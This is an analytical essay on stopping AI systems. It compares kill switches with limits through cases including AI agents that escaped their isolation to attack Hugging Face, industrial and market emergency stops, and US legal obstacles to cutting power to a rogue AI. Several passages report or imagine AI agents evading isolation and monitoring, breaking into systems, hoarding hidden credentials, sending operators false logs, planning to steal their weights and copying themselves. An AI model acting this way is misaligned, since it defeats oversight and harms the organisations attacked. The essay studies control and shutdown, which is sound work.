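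Doctors then check about 10% of renewals, so a mistake that happens once has about a 90% chance of going unreviewed. A mistake that keeps happening will occur about ten times on average before a doctor sees it.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state medical licensing board sent a letter in April calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, and state officials responded the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The pilot continued. Utah could have stopped it, but the officials responsible for that decision had approved the pilot and wanted its results.

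There were reasons to continue the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce describes such pilots as 12-month tests that provide evidence before the state changes its laws permanently, and it points to shortages of medical staff in most counties, particularly in mental health. Requiring a doctor's approval does more harm where doctors are scarce, because patients who can't get it may go without treatment. This supports relaxing the limit at some point, but it doesn't establish whether 250 cases is the right point.

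### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI already had a limit in place, but it failed. The agents in its July test were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who examined the incident at OpenAI's offices for the evaluation organisation METR, report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

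OpenAI had a chance to deal with the problem before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents caused an outage in an internal system on July 4. The security team closed one of the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the system and allowed the tests to resume. By July 8, agents were communicating and reaching the internet again. Another team had noticed both behaviours in late May, but the leaders responding to the outage repaired the isolation without understanding how it had failed or knowing how far the agents' communication had gone.

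Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems by cutting off the agents' access on July 13. Three days later, the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it still didn't know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI made the connection on July 20.

Chance may also have helped contain the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time early on July 12, including those of every central coordinator they had identified, but they could not find out why. The attack then slowed before Hugging Face had finished responding.

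OpenAI's own ability to stop the agents mattered only later. From July 13 to 19, agents broke further into the company's internal research systems. The alert on July 19 finally led staff to start shutting down the test runs. The company then quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, postponed large training runs and held back a new model. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold. Members of Congress introduced several bills after the incident.

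Besides isolating the agents in these tests, OpenAI could have monitored their written reasoning, as it already did for most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Under the new rule on pausing within 30 minutes, staff might then have stopped the runs in time.

OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident, so it knew what to look for, but a margin of more than a day leaves room for a slower alert. It is less certain that people would have acted on the alert, since staff had let an earlier test continue after the June 27 warning. In the long term, OpenAI plans to have severe alerts shut down the activity automatically.

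A limit on computing power might also have helped. OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible had used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning. Many were working on tasks that may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. If OpenAI had made agents give up on such tasks sooner, it would probably have lost few correct answers.

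However, the agents shared their work, so one could continue where another left off. A cap on each agent might not have limited what the group could do. OpenAI has not tested this, and a link between heavy reasoning and misbehaviour doesn't prove that a cap would have prevented the attack.

Limits on other companies' models made it harder for Hugging Face to respond to the attack. It first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

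The filters on these commercial models are the same kind of control that Anthropic tightened to bring Fable back. Their ongoing burden can extend beyond annoying a few programmers. In July, they forced a company under attack to find another model soon after the intrusion. Hugging Face recommends that defenders keep a capable model ready on their own hardware, but it doesn't conclude that developers should remove the filters. Its recommendation depends on a capable model having open weights.

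Researchers told Axios for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI is strengthening isolation anyway, and it now requires monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. It treats isolation as a limit that usually works but needs a working stop as a backup.

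### What four cases can and cannot show

The four controls can't be compared directly because they weren't assigned at random and the systems differ too much. Isolation failed badly at OpenAI, but it was holding capable agents that were looking for a way out. Waymo's cars handled work zones badly and so drove into them, and Nolla's AI chooses from a list of creams. A ranking of the controls by the harm that followed would mostly reflect differences between the systems.

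The four cases are also ones that reached the news. An approval rule that prevents an accident may leave nothing to report, and nobody writes about a company that stops one faulty session and starts another. We also don't know what would have happened otherwise. Criminals might have used the Amazon technique to do serious damage in June, or nobody might have used it.

None of the cases tests a cap on the computing power used for training. They also provide little evidence about whether an advanced system would resist being switched off. The agents in July evaded their isolation to do better on a test, which is worrying but different from resisting a shutdown.

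A single case can still disprove a general claim. Anthropic withdrew a widely used hosted model on the day it received an order, so a same-day stop is possible. California restricted one part of a service while the rest continued, so regulators sometimes have an option between a full stop and no action. OpenAI's isolation had been failing since May, so a limit already in force does not always protect from the start.

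The cases also complicate the claim that a kill switch leaves a system's usefulness intact. Fable came back with a filter that blocks harmless requests more often, and OpenAI's research resumed slowly under stricter isolation and monitoring. The earlier cost model included the loss while a system is off, but not the loss from any new limits that people demand before they turn it back on.

Compute limits may be worth having, but an owner who chooses a kill switch to avoid them may only be delaying them until someone first uses the switch.

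## Emergency stops and limits in factories and financial markets

Factories, chemical plants and stock exchanges have used emergency stops and limits together for decades, and engineers and regulators have revised the rules after many failures. AI companies can learn from this experience, although some of the lessons depend on conditions that AI systems don't meet.

### The emergency stop as a backup

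A metal press can crush a hand before anyone reaches the stop button, so its designers rely mainly on protection that needs no decision, such as a guard that keeps hands out or a switch that cuts the motor when someone opens the guard. The International Organization for Standardization ranks safety measures in ISO 12100, its general standard on machine safety. Designers should first design out hazards, then add guards and protective devices against those that remain, and finally warn users about any remaining risk.

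Emergency stops have their own standard, ISO 13850. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), classes them as a complementary measure and forbids manufacturers to substitute them for guards or other safety functions. The first edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), described them as a backup in case something else fails.

ISO requires a machine's emergency stop to work at all times, need only one human action, and override everything the machine is doing except functions such as releasing a trapped person. The design must also let people press the button without first considering the consequences. Many AI systems would not meet this last requirement, because stopping them can harm customers so much that staff would hesitate. A company could come closer by giving staff a narrow stop, such as one that halts a single session, and a fallback they have already tried.

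Releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the machine, so someone has to decide separately to start it. OpenAI might have benefited from a similar rule in July, when it let its tests resume before it understood how the agents had got out.

Some machines stop unless a person keeps acting. Every walk-behind mower sold in the United States since 1982 has a lever that must stop the blades within three seconds of the user letting go. Train drivers have long held down a pedal that works in a similar way, but in the Waterfall accident near Sydney in 2003, the driver had a fatal heart attack and his body kept the pedal pressed. Many trains now also require the driver to respond to a regular signal. Mark Nitzberg's proposed chip, which needs a message every minute, would have the same weakness as the pedal if a program sent the messages without anyone checking the system.

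### Why an abrupt stop can be dangerous

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. *Stop Categories*, a guide from the robot maker Universal Robots, explains how they differ, and wenglor's *Stop Category* explains which ones operators may use in an emergency. The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent for the coding agent in the earlier example.

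| Category | How the machine stops | Allowed in an emergency? | Equivalent for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | Yes | End the program and withdraw its passwords immediately |
| 1 | The controls bring the machine to rest, then cut the power | Yes | Let it finish or undo the current change, then withdraw its passwords |
| 2 | The controls bring the machine to rest and leave the power on | No | Pause it but leave its passwords working |

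Cutting a machine's power at once can be unsafe. A heavy machine may keep moving, and Schneider Electric warns users of its industrial controls to stay out of the working area while a machine coasts to a halt. A robot arm may leave its programmed path because each joint brakes as fast as it can, according to the *Glossaries* of a robot manual. Some machines hold a metal part with an electromagnet, which drops the part when the power fails. ISO therefore notes that equipment such as magnetic clamps and brakes may have to keep running during an emergency stop.

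An AI agent can cause similar trouble if it stops halfway through a task. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and deletes each old copy before writing the new one. Ending the program between those two steps would lose records that a controlled stop would save. But if the agent is deleting tables by mistake, letting it finish makes the damage worse. A controlled stop also works only if the agent still follows commands.

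The ban on category 2 stops in emergencies is relevant to OpenAI's rule that staff must pause a suspicious agent within 30 minutes. A pause that leaves the agent's access intact relies on the surrounding software to stop the agent from acting, and that software may be what has failed.

### Automatic stops in chemical plants

Pressure in a chemical reactor can rise faster than staff can respond, so many plants have an automatic stop called a *safety instrumented system*. A sensor measures the pressure, a controller compares it with a set limit, and a valve shuts off the supply if the pressure is too high. Engineers keep this system separate from the equipment that runs the plant day to day, so one fault is less likely to disable both.

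The *probability of failure on demand*, or PFD, is the chance that a shutdown system does nothing in an emergency. The system can also fail by shutting down a healthy plant, which engineers call a *spurious trip*.

Suppose a hidden fault disables the system once every 50 years on average, or 0.02 times a year, and staff test the system once a year. A fault is equally likely to occur at any time between tests, so it stays hidden for half a year on average. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is then 0.02 × ½ = 0.01, so the system fails in one emergency out of 100. Monthly tests would lower the PFD to about 0.0008.

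Installing more systems can reduce either kind of failure. If each system causes one spurious trip every ten years, the options compare as follows.

| Arrangement | PFD with yearly tests | Spurious trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Two systems, either of which can stop the plant | 0.00013 | 0.2 |
| Two systems that must agree | 0.02 | Close to 0 |
| Three systems, any two of which must agree | 0.0004 | Close to 0 |

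With two systems, the plant must choose between missing fewer emergencies and having fewer false alarms. A third improves both compared with a single system. However, the figures assume that the systems fail independently and that staff quickly repair one that gives a false alarm. If 5% of hidden faults disabled two systems at once, perhaps because the same dirt blocked both sensors, those faults alone would give the pair a PFD of 0.0005. Two AI monitors built on the same model could likewise miss the same attack.

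The kill switch in the earlier cost example worked 80% of the time, so its probability of failure on demand (PFD) was 0.2. International standards for safety instrumented systems require a PFD below 0.1 even at their lowest level. Lowering the switch's PFD to 0.1 would cut its expected yearly cost against slow harm from 33 to 24. Against fast harm, most of which happens before the stop, the cost would fall only from 73 to 69, still more than the limit's cost of 55.

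### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. When the software went into use on August 1, a setting that Knight had reused activated an old function on the eighth server, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). This function split large orders into small ones, but because of a change in 2005, it no longer stopped when it had bought or sold enough.

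Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account that collected the unwanted shares, but the limit wasn't connected to the software sending the orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion it didn't have. Its position grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit would have blocked further orders within about a second.

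A slower, manual stop would also have helped. If the loss built up evenly, disconnecting the server after five minutes would have saved about $410 million. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool sent no alerts and didn't show the limits. Its figures also lagged when trading was heavy. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the order system and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

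Staff instead tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too. They had also missed a chance to catch the fault before the market opened, when the system sent them 97 emails that mentioned it. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

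Knight was already subject to the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, seem to be duplicates, or have an unreasonable price or size (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and checked that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under the rule.

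Firms still struggle to apply the rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's own regulator, describes firms that set limits at unreasonable levels or lack adequate procedures to ensure that temporary increases end. A limit can therefore pass an annual review without restricting anything.

When firms set this kind of limit well, it rarely gets in the way, because ordinary orders stay far below it. An AI company could similarly let the coding agent delete two tables a day freely but require approval for any more. In the earlier example, the agent would then have destroyed two tables instead of 20, and on most days nobody would notice the limit. This weakens the claim that limits, unlike kill switches, must reduce what a system can do.

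### Halting a whole market

Exchanges can also stop everyone's trading at once. If the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m.

The US exchanges used the 7% halt four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. On March 16, the index reached the trigger one second after the market opened. In the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges and their advisers from trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time.

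Even so, CME, the main exchange for futures on the index, had to halt its own trading manually after hearing of each halt on a conference call. It did so about a minute late, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays. The exchanges had rehearsed these halts and opened the call before each one began. A stop across several AI companies' data centres would probably be less orderly without similar practice.

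Regulators and exchanges took decades to settle on the current triggers. The first ones, introduced after the crash of October 1987, were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, then equal to 12% and 19%. The exchanges later raised them to 350 and 550 points, but share prices rose faster. When the first halt came in October 1997, 350 points was a fall of only 4.5%, and many in the industry thought the halt unnecessary. The exchanges then switched to percentages, starting at 10%. In May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes without triggering a halt, so the exchanges lowered the first trigger to 7%.

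At the start of 2016, China introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and closed it for the day if the fall reached 7%. Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) reports that the market fell 7% on both Monday, January 4, and Thursday, January 7. That Thursday, trading ended less than half an hour after it began. The exchanges suspended the rule from the next day. A spokesman for the regulator said that the rule had not been the main cause of the slump, but that its harm outweighed its benefits. BOFIT (2016), a Bank of Finland research institute, reports that the regulator also accepted that the rule had made prices more volatile.

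China's triggers were only two percentage points apart, so a trader who saw the first halt had reason to expect the second soon. After the 1997 halts, US officials and exchanges suspected that low triggers set close together added to the selling.

### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

Economists call the possible rush to sell before a halt the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a mathematical model of a market. During a halt, investors can't sell in response to bad news, so they are less willing to hold shares when a halt is likely. Some sell early, which lowers the price and makes a halt even more likely.

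The researchers also examined trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that prices became more volatile as the market approached a trigger, and that volatility rose faster close to it. These findings match the model. But markets usually become more volatile when they fall, whether or not a halt is near, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase the trigger caused.

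The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that the index fell just over 6% on March 11, 2020, without reaching the 7% trigger, and that prices fell further after each of the four halts, which suggests the trigger wasn't drawing prices toward it. This evidence is weak because it comes from only a few days and doesn't show how fast prices would have fallen without a trigger. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% trigger, which has never been reached.

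The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, used more detailed trading data from March 2020 and found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before a halt. Its members operate the halts, so it has an interest in finding that they work. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found mixed effects. Prices were more volatile just after trading resumed, but people bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. Hui Chen told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious signs of breaking down before those halts and would probably have been fine without them.

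The evidence from China is less favourable to halts. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the breakers failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustments to news. According to *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020), the longer a share had been hard to trade, the larger its largest sell orders grew. That is consistent with a magnet effect, but ordinary panic could produce the same pattern.

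A magnet effect seems more likely when the trigger is close to normal price movements and the halt is long. This would explain why China's rule failed within days while the evidence from the United States is mixed. Chen recommends setting wider triggers in more volatile markets and looking for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on prices alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* also finds, in theory, that a trigger based on volatility would weaken the effect.

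Some exchanges use price limits instead of trading halts or alongside them. A price limit blocks trades outside a set range while other trading continues. In a computer simulation, *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that a halt and a price limit prevented falls about equally well when both used the same price range and time window. The result applies only to falls in a single share caused by mistaken orders. Real investors can also react to the combination of controls. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that, by one measure, the pull of a share's upper price limit was six times stronger when the whole market was close to a halt. The sample was small, but the finding suggests that designers should test a stop and a limit together as well as separately.

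### What carries over to AI

Unlike a factory machine, which has a known safe state, usually at rest with the power off, a general-purpose AI model has no single safe state, because the same model may be drafting a letter for one customer and moving records for another. A developer could define a safe way to stop for each important use, but it doesn't know everything its customers do with the model.

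The person who installs an emergency stop on a factory press also knows in advance which machinery it controls. An AI agent, unlike a press, may have launched other agents or stored passwords elsewhere. Whether a stop could reach all of those agents depends partly on who controls the computers they run on.

The calculation for chemical plants assumes that faults appear at random, so a valve is no more likely to stick when someone needs to close it. But an attacker can prepare an AI agent to resist a stop, as the KillBench tests showed. An AI company could therefore test its switch every month and still greatly underestimate how often the switch would fail against an attacker. The company's tests should include agents that try to avoid the stop.

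Markets are a better comparison for AI services than machines are, because traders, like AI customers, can anticipate a stop. Customers who expected an AI service to close for weeks might rush to finish their work or move to another provider, much as investors may sell before a long halt. They would have less reason to rush or leave if they expected a short interruption with a good fallback. This is only an analogy, since no study has looked for a magnet effect among AI users.

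Despite these differences, it still makes sense to put automatic limits first and keep a manual stop as a backup. Factories adopted this practice because machines can injure people faster than people can react, and software can act even faster. The Knight case also supports disconnecting a faulty system before trying to repair it, unless an abrupt stop would do more harm.

Limits on quantity, like the one Knight failed to connect, protect only against harm that depends on large quantities. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte even at one byte per weight, so a cap on outgoing data could stop an agent from copying the model out of a data centre. The cap would not stop the agent from sending out a password or one page of instructions for making a weapon.

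## Whether a stop order could be carried out

An official who orders an AI system to stop may first have to find out which computers it runs on, who controls them, and whether the law lets anyone switch them off. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), examines how US authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the system's power quickly enough.

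The white paper concerns *loss of control*, a term borrowed from a 2025 report on emergency preparedness by the research organisation RAND. Loss of control occurs when people fail to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. The term excludes criminal misuse and ordinary malfunctions, because in those cases officials can order the system's owner to act.

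### From monitoring to cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six steps. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the activity | The developer, or the firm using the model | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
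| 2 | Disconnect the system from networks or withdraw its passwords, voluntarily | The developer or a cloud company | The system has passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
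| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the system | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the data centre's operator | Many companies must act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Cut the grid power | A utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the data centre running, or the system uses computers abroad |

Officials would consider cutting the power only after the earlier steps had failed. The white paper gives four reasons those steps might fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or may be unable to act. The system may be using the developer's own passwords and monitoring against the developer. Or people may not agree in time that they have lost control.

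If each of the first four steps had an independent 20% chance of failing, all four would fail in one emergency out of 625. But Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could cause several failures at once by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, or by sending them false monitoring data. The steps would then fail together far more often.

So far there are only early signs that an AI agent could prevent a stop order from being carried out. In tests, some agents may have been able to get around monitoring, and some have obtained passwords and accounts that their operators didn't know about. Neither ability shows that an agent could persuade a data centre's staff to leave it running.

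### An agent on leased machines

Colgan and colleagues describe an imaginary case in which a power cut might be useful. A developer licenses a frontier model to a mid-sized firm, which *fine-tunes* it, or trains it further, for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased machines in a colocation data centre, a building that several companies can share. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines.

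Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more passwords for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of the passwords to revoke. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees, and it sends the firm false logs so that the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

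The firm could still switch off its machines if a victim or the police convinced it that the logs were false, and so could the data centre's operator. A power cut would be useful only if both refused or could not be reached in time.

Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous system. In an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. The legal gap therefore matters most when the harm is serious enough to justify a forced shutdown but not enough for officials to ignore the law. That range may be fairly narrow, since most companies would probably cooperate once they knew their machines were attacking hospitals.

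### Why a power cut might not stop the system

The white paper identifies five reasons a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty.

Locating an agent may be difficult because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The data centres that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have trained it. In an appendix to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggest tracing a system through its internet address. But the address may belong to a computer that the agent has taken over to relay its messages, while the model runs somewhere else.

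Cutting grid power to the right building may still not turn off its computers. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. PJM, which operates the grid from Chicago to Virginia, has recorded at least three large switches to backup power since July 2024. In the latest, on July 22, 2026, a transmission line fault in Virginia led data centres to move about 3,800 megawatts of demand to backup power. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes it as the largest such transfer PJM has experienced.

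The data centres' own equipment switches them to backup power automatically. Power Magazine reports that in the 2024 event, which involved about 1,500 megawatts, no utility equipment disconnected the data centres. Systems inside them counted voltage disturbances and typically switched to backup power after three within a minute. Most of the demand then stayed off the grid for hours. Engineers designed these systems to protect computers from grid faults, but the systems would also keep a rogue agent running if an official tried to stop it by cutting the grid supply.

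If a court took three days to order a data centre disconnected from the grid, and the generators had fuel for two more, the agent would keep running for five days, or longer if the operator received more fuel. Officials could send someone to turn off the generators, but that person could probably turn off the servers too, so cutting the grid power would add little to an ordinary shutdown.

A sudden disconnection also disturbs the grid. In 2024, the voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators had to take equipment out of service to bring it down. According to PJM, the 2026 event caused large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant reliability problems. The grid would usually absorb the loss of one data centre more easily, but an order covering many might have to take effect in stages.

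### The missing legal power

Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that US grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial customer to stop a rogue AI. They also don't cover the possibility that software running in one building might endanger people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but an agent could copy itself elsewhere while they waited.

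The federal government has used its emergency powers over data centres' electricity use to reduce demand on the grid. During a cold spell in January 2026, the energy secretary authorised the grid operator PJM to tell data centres and other large sites to switch on their backup generators. Bloomberg's *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households* (2026) reports that the aim was to leave more electricity for homes and hospitals. The Energy Department gave data centres similar instructions during a heatwave that summer, according to Hale's *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (2026). These measures would not stop an AI system, because the computers keep running on backup power.

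If companies won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to stop a system is through the courts, and that cutting its power is at best a weak backstop. They criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system instead of how to carry out the decision. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds that even who should decide is unsettled, as are what a switch should shut off and when its use would be justified.

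The white paper covers only US domestic authority and leaves out international coordination and controls on the model itself. It also assumes that the agent can't quickly re-establish itself on other machines, though Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. If an agent could make a working copy every 12 hours, and each copy could do the same, one agent would become 64 during a three-day wait for a court order, and stopping the original data centre would achieve very little.

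However, their scenario begins after several easier responses have failed, so it shows that US authorities can't rely on a power cut but doesn't show that they are unable to stop most AI systems. How much control they have depends largely on who holds copies of the model.

### A model that only its maker runs

A developer that keeps the weights to itself can stop every authorised copy, either directly or through the cloud company that hosts the model. Software often lets one company control all the computers that run a powerful system, even though, as Axios points out, there are many of them and no single plug to pull. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day it received the government's order, without cutting power to the computers.

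The best reply to warnings that nobody could switch off a rogue AI is that the most powerful AI systems in everyday use run in corporate data centres, where an ordinary shutdown works. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* that self-serving hype about rogue AI after the Hugging Face attack steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. If most harmful systems run on known machines, better monitoring and a clear rule about who may stop them would probably help more than a new way to cut the power.

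A company may still be reluctant to stop a profitable system. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that companies have explained away earlier warning signs rather than taking their models offline. When tests showed models planning to steal their own weights, some companies dismissed the results because the models seemed too incompetent to succeed or the situation seemed contrived. That could have been reasonable for a weak model, but a company that gets used to dismissing such results may keep doing so when a model is dangerous.

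People may also notice the danger too late. According to *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, faster shutdown mechanisms might help only a little if a system's abilities grow faster than people expect. The July incident supports part of this concern, because OpenAI took 11 days to notice what agents on its own systems were doing.

Stopping the model doesn't stop everything an agent has started. An ordinary program the agent has installed on a victim's computer will keep running until the victim finds and removes it. If the agent has copied the weights to a computer the developer doesn't control, the developer can't shut off that copy, just as the maker of an open-weight model can't shut off copies that others have downloaded.

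### A model licensed to other firms

Licensing a model to another firm can also give that firm control of the off-switch. In the Brown scenario, the developer can stop the copies in its own data centres but not the firm's fine-tuned agent. The firm can stop that agent, the data centre's operator can shut down the machines it runs on, and network companies can try to cut its connections. Each organisation whose systems the agent has entered can also lock it out, as Hugging Face did in July.

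Much therefore depends on responders knowing whom to call. The developer may know who the customer is but not where its machines are, while the data centre's operator may know which machines the customer rents but not what runs on them. If finding the right person at each of three organisations takes four hours, half a day passes before anyone gives an order. A list of emergency contacts, agreed when the licence begins, could remove most of that delay at very little cost.

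A developer could instead license the model only on machines it can reach, or require the customer's copy to get regular permission to keep running. Either arrangement would restore the developer's ability to shut the model off, but Castro's objection to off-switches in chips would also apply. That objection could matter even more to a bank or hospital that licensed its own copy to avoid depending on someone else's service.

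### An open-weight model

Nobody can stop every copy of an open-weight model. Anyone who runs a copy can switch it off, and a court can order a particular data centre to do so. When Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines after the July attack, it could have stopped that copy at any time, but the model's maker, Z.ai, could not have. A maker can withdraw the file, which may slow the spread of new copies, but existing ones still work.

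Responders may still be able to stop an incident without stopping the model everywhere. If one criminal runs an open-weight model on one rented server, the company that owns the server can end the attack. This approach fails if many people use the model to cause harm, or if an agent spreads itself.

Stopping nearly all of an agent's copies may not be enough. Suppose authorities have a 99% chance of stopping each copy, independent of the others. With ten copies, they have about a 90% chance of stopping them all. With 1,000 copies, an average of ten will survive, and the chance of stopping every one is less than 1 in 20,000. A few surviving copies matter a great deal if any one of them can start the process again, but much less if each can do only a little damage.

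The MIRI researchers think data centres would be technically fairly easy to shut down, but they are unsure whether anyone could stop a system that had spread across personal computers. They suggest studying last resorts such as shutting down parts of the electricity grid, using cyberweapons, or disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse. In RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) also considers extreme options: an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to use against the rogue system.

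Vermeer chose measures that a single actor could in principle carry out at short notice. The first two would disrupt hospitals, payment systems and emergency services over a huge area. They might be worth considering against a system that was about to kill a very large number of people, but a government seems unlikely to use them on an uncertain warning. If it waited until it was certain, it might act too late.

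For this reason, the MIRI researchers also propose measures to slow a rogue system's spread in advance. Cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms could check who their customers are, which would make it harder for an AI to rent computers or earn money. Security teams could look for software flaws it might use to spread. These restrictions would give people more time to carry out a stop, much as throttling does, though identity checks would inconvenience many ordinary customers every day.

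Keeping the weights private would do more to preserve the ability to shut a model off. The researchers see no technological hurdle to restricting the release of dangerous models, whereas there are no working prototypes of models that run only on particular hardware. Restricting release would also deprive defenders of models like the one Hugging Face used in July. But once a dangerous model's weights are public, a later government can't regain control by passing a law.

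### Hospitals, banks and other dependent services

A stop that works can still do serious harm to the people who rely on the system. In *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn that AI is becoming essential to energy grids, transport and communications networks. They write that a failed model at a bank might produce an unnecessary fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility might leave people without electricity or water.

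If a bank's fraud model stopped altogether, the bank would have to let payments through with weaker checks or hold them until staff could review them. A hospital might be able to write its letters by hand for a few days but need an immediate substitute for a system that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. How long each service can manage without AI should therefore affect how quickly and completely anyone stops the model behind it.

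Cutting the power to a whole building is especially indiscriminate. In a shared data centre, the rogue agent's machines might be next to servers belonging to a clinic or a payments company. All of them would switch to backup power, so if officials then turned off the generators, the clinic and the payments company would lose service too. Shutting down only the agent's machines would avoid this, provided the operator knew which ones they were.

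Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI helps to manage the electricity grid, which in turn powers the data centres that run AI. If a grid operator relied on a hosted model, an order to shut down that model could remove a tool the operator was using to keep the power on. The operator would need to know about the order beforehand and have another way to balance supply and demand.

The disruption can last much longer than the stop. Suppose a hospital's AI drafts 1,000 discharge letters a day, and staff can write 400 without it. After a three-day stop, the hospital has a backlog of 1,800 letters. If the restored system can draft 1,200 a day, 200 more than the hospital normally needs, clearing the backlog takes another nine days. The activation cost in the earlier cost model should include all 12 days.

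In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. A useful plan would start with a list of every task that depends on the model, including those that suppliers use it for. For each task, managers would decide how long it could wait and what would replace the model. They would then test the replacement by turning the model off in a drill, preferably at a busy time.

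A second AI system is a good fallback only if the same order wouldn't stop it too. Two products from different companies may use the same underlying model or run in the same data centre. Even a separate system may become overloaded if thousands of organisations switch to it at once. Essential services could reserve capacity in advance, but they would have to pay for it every month, even if the main system was never stopped.

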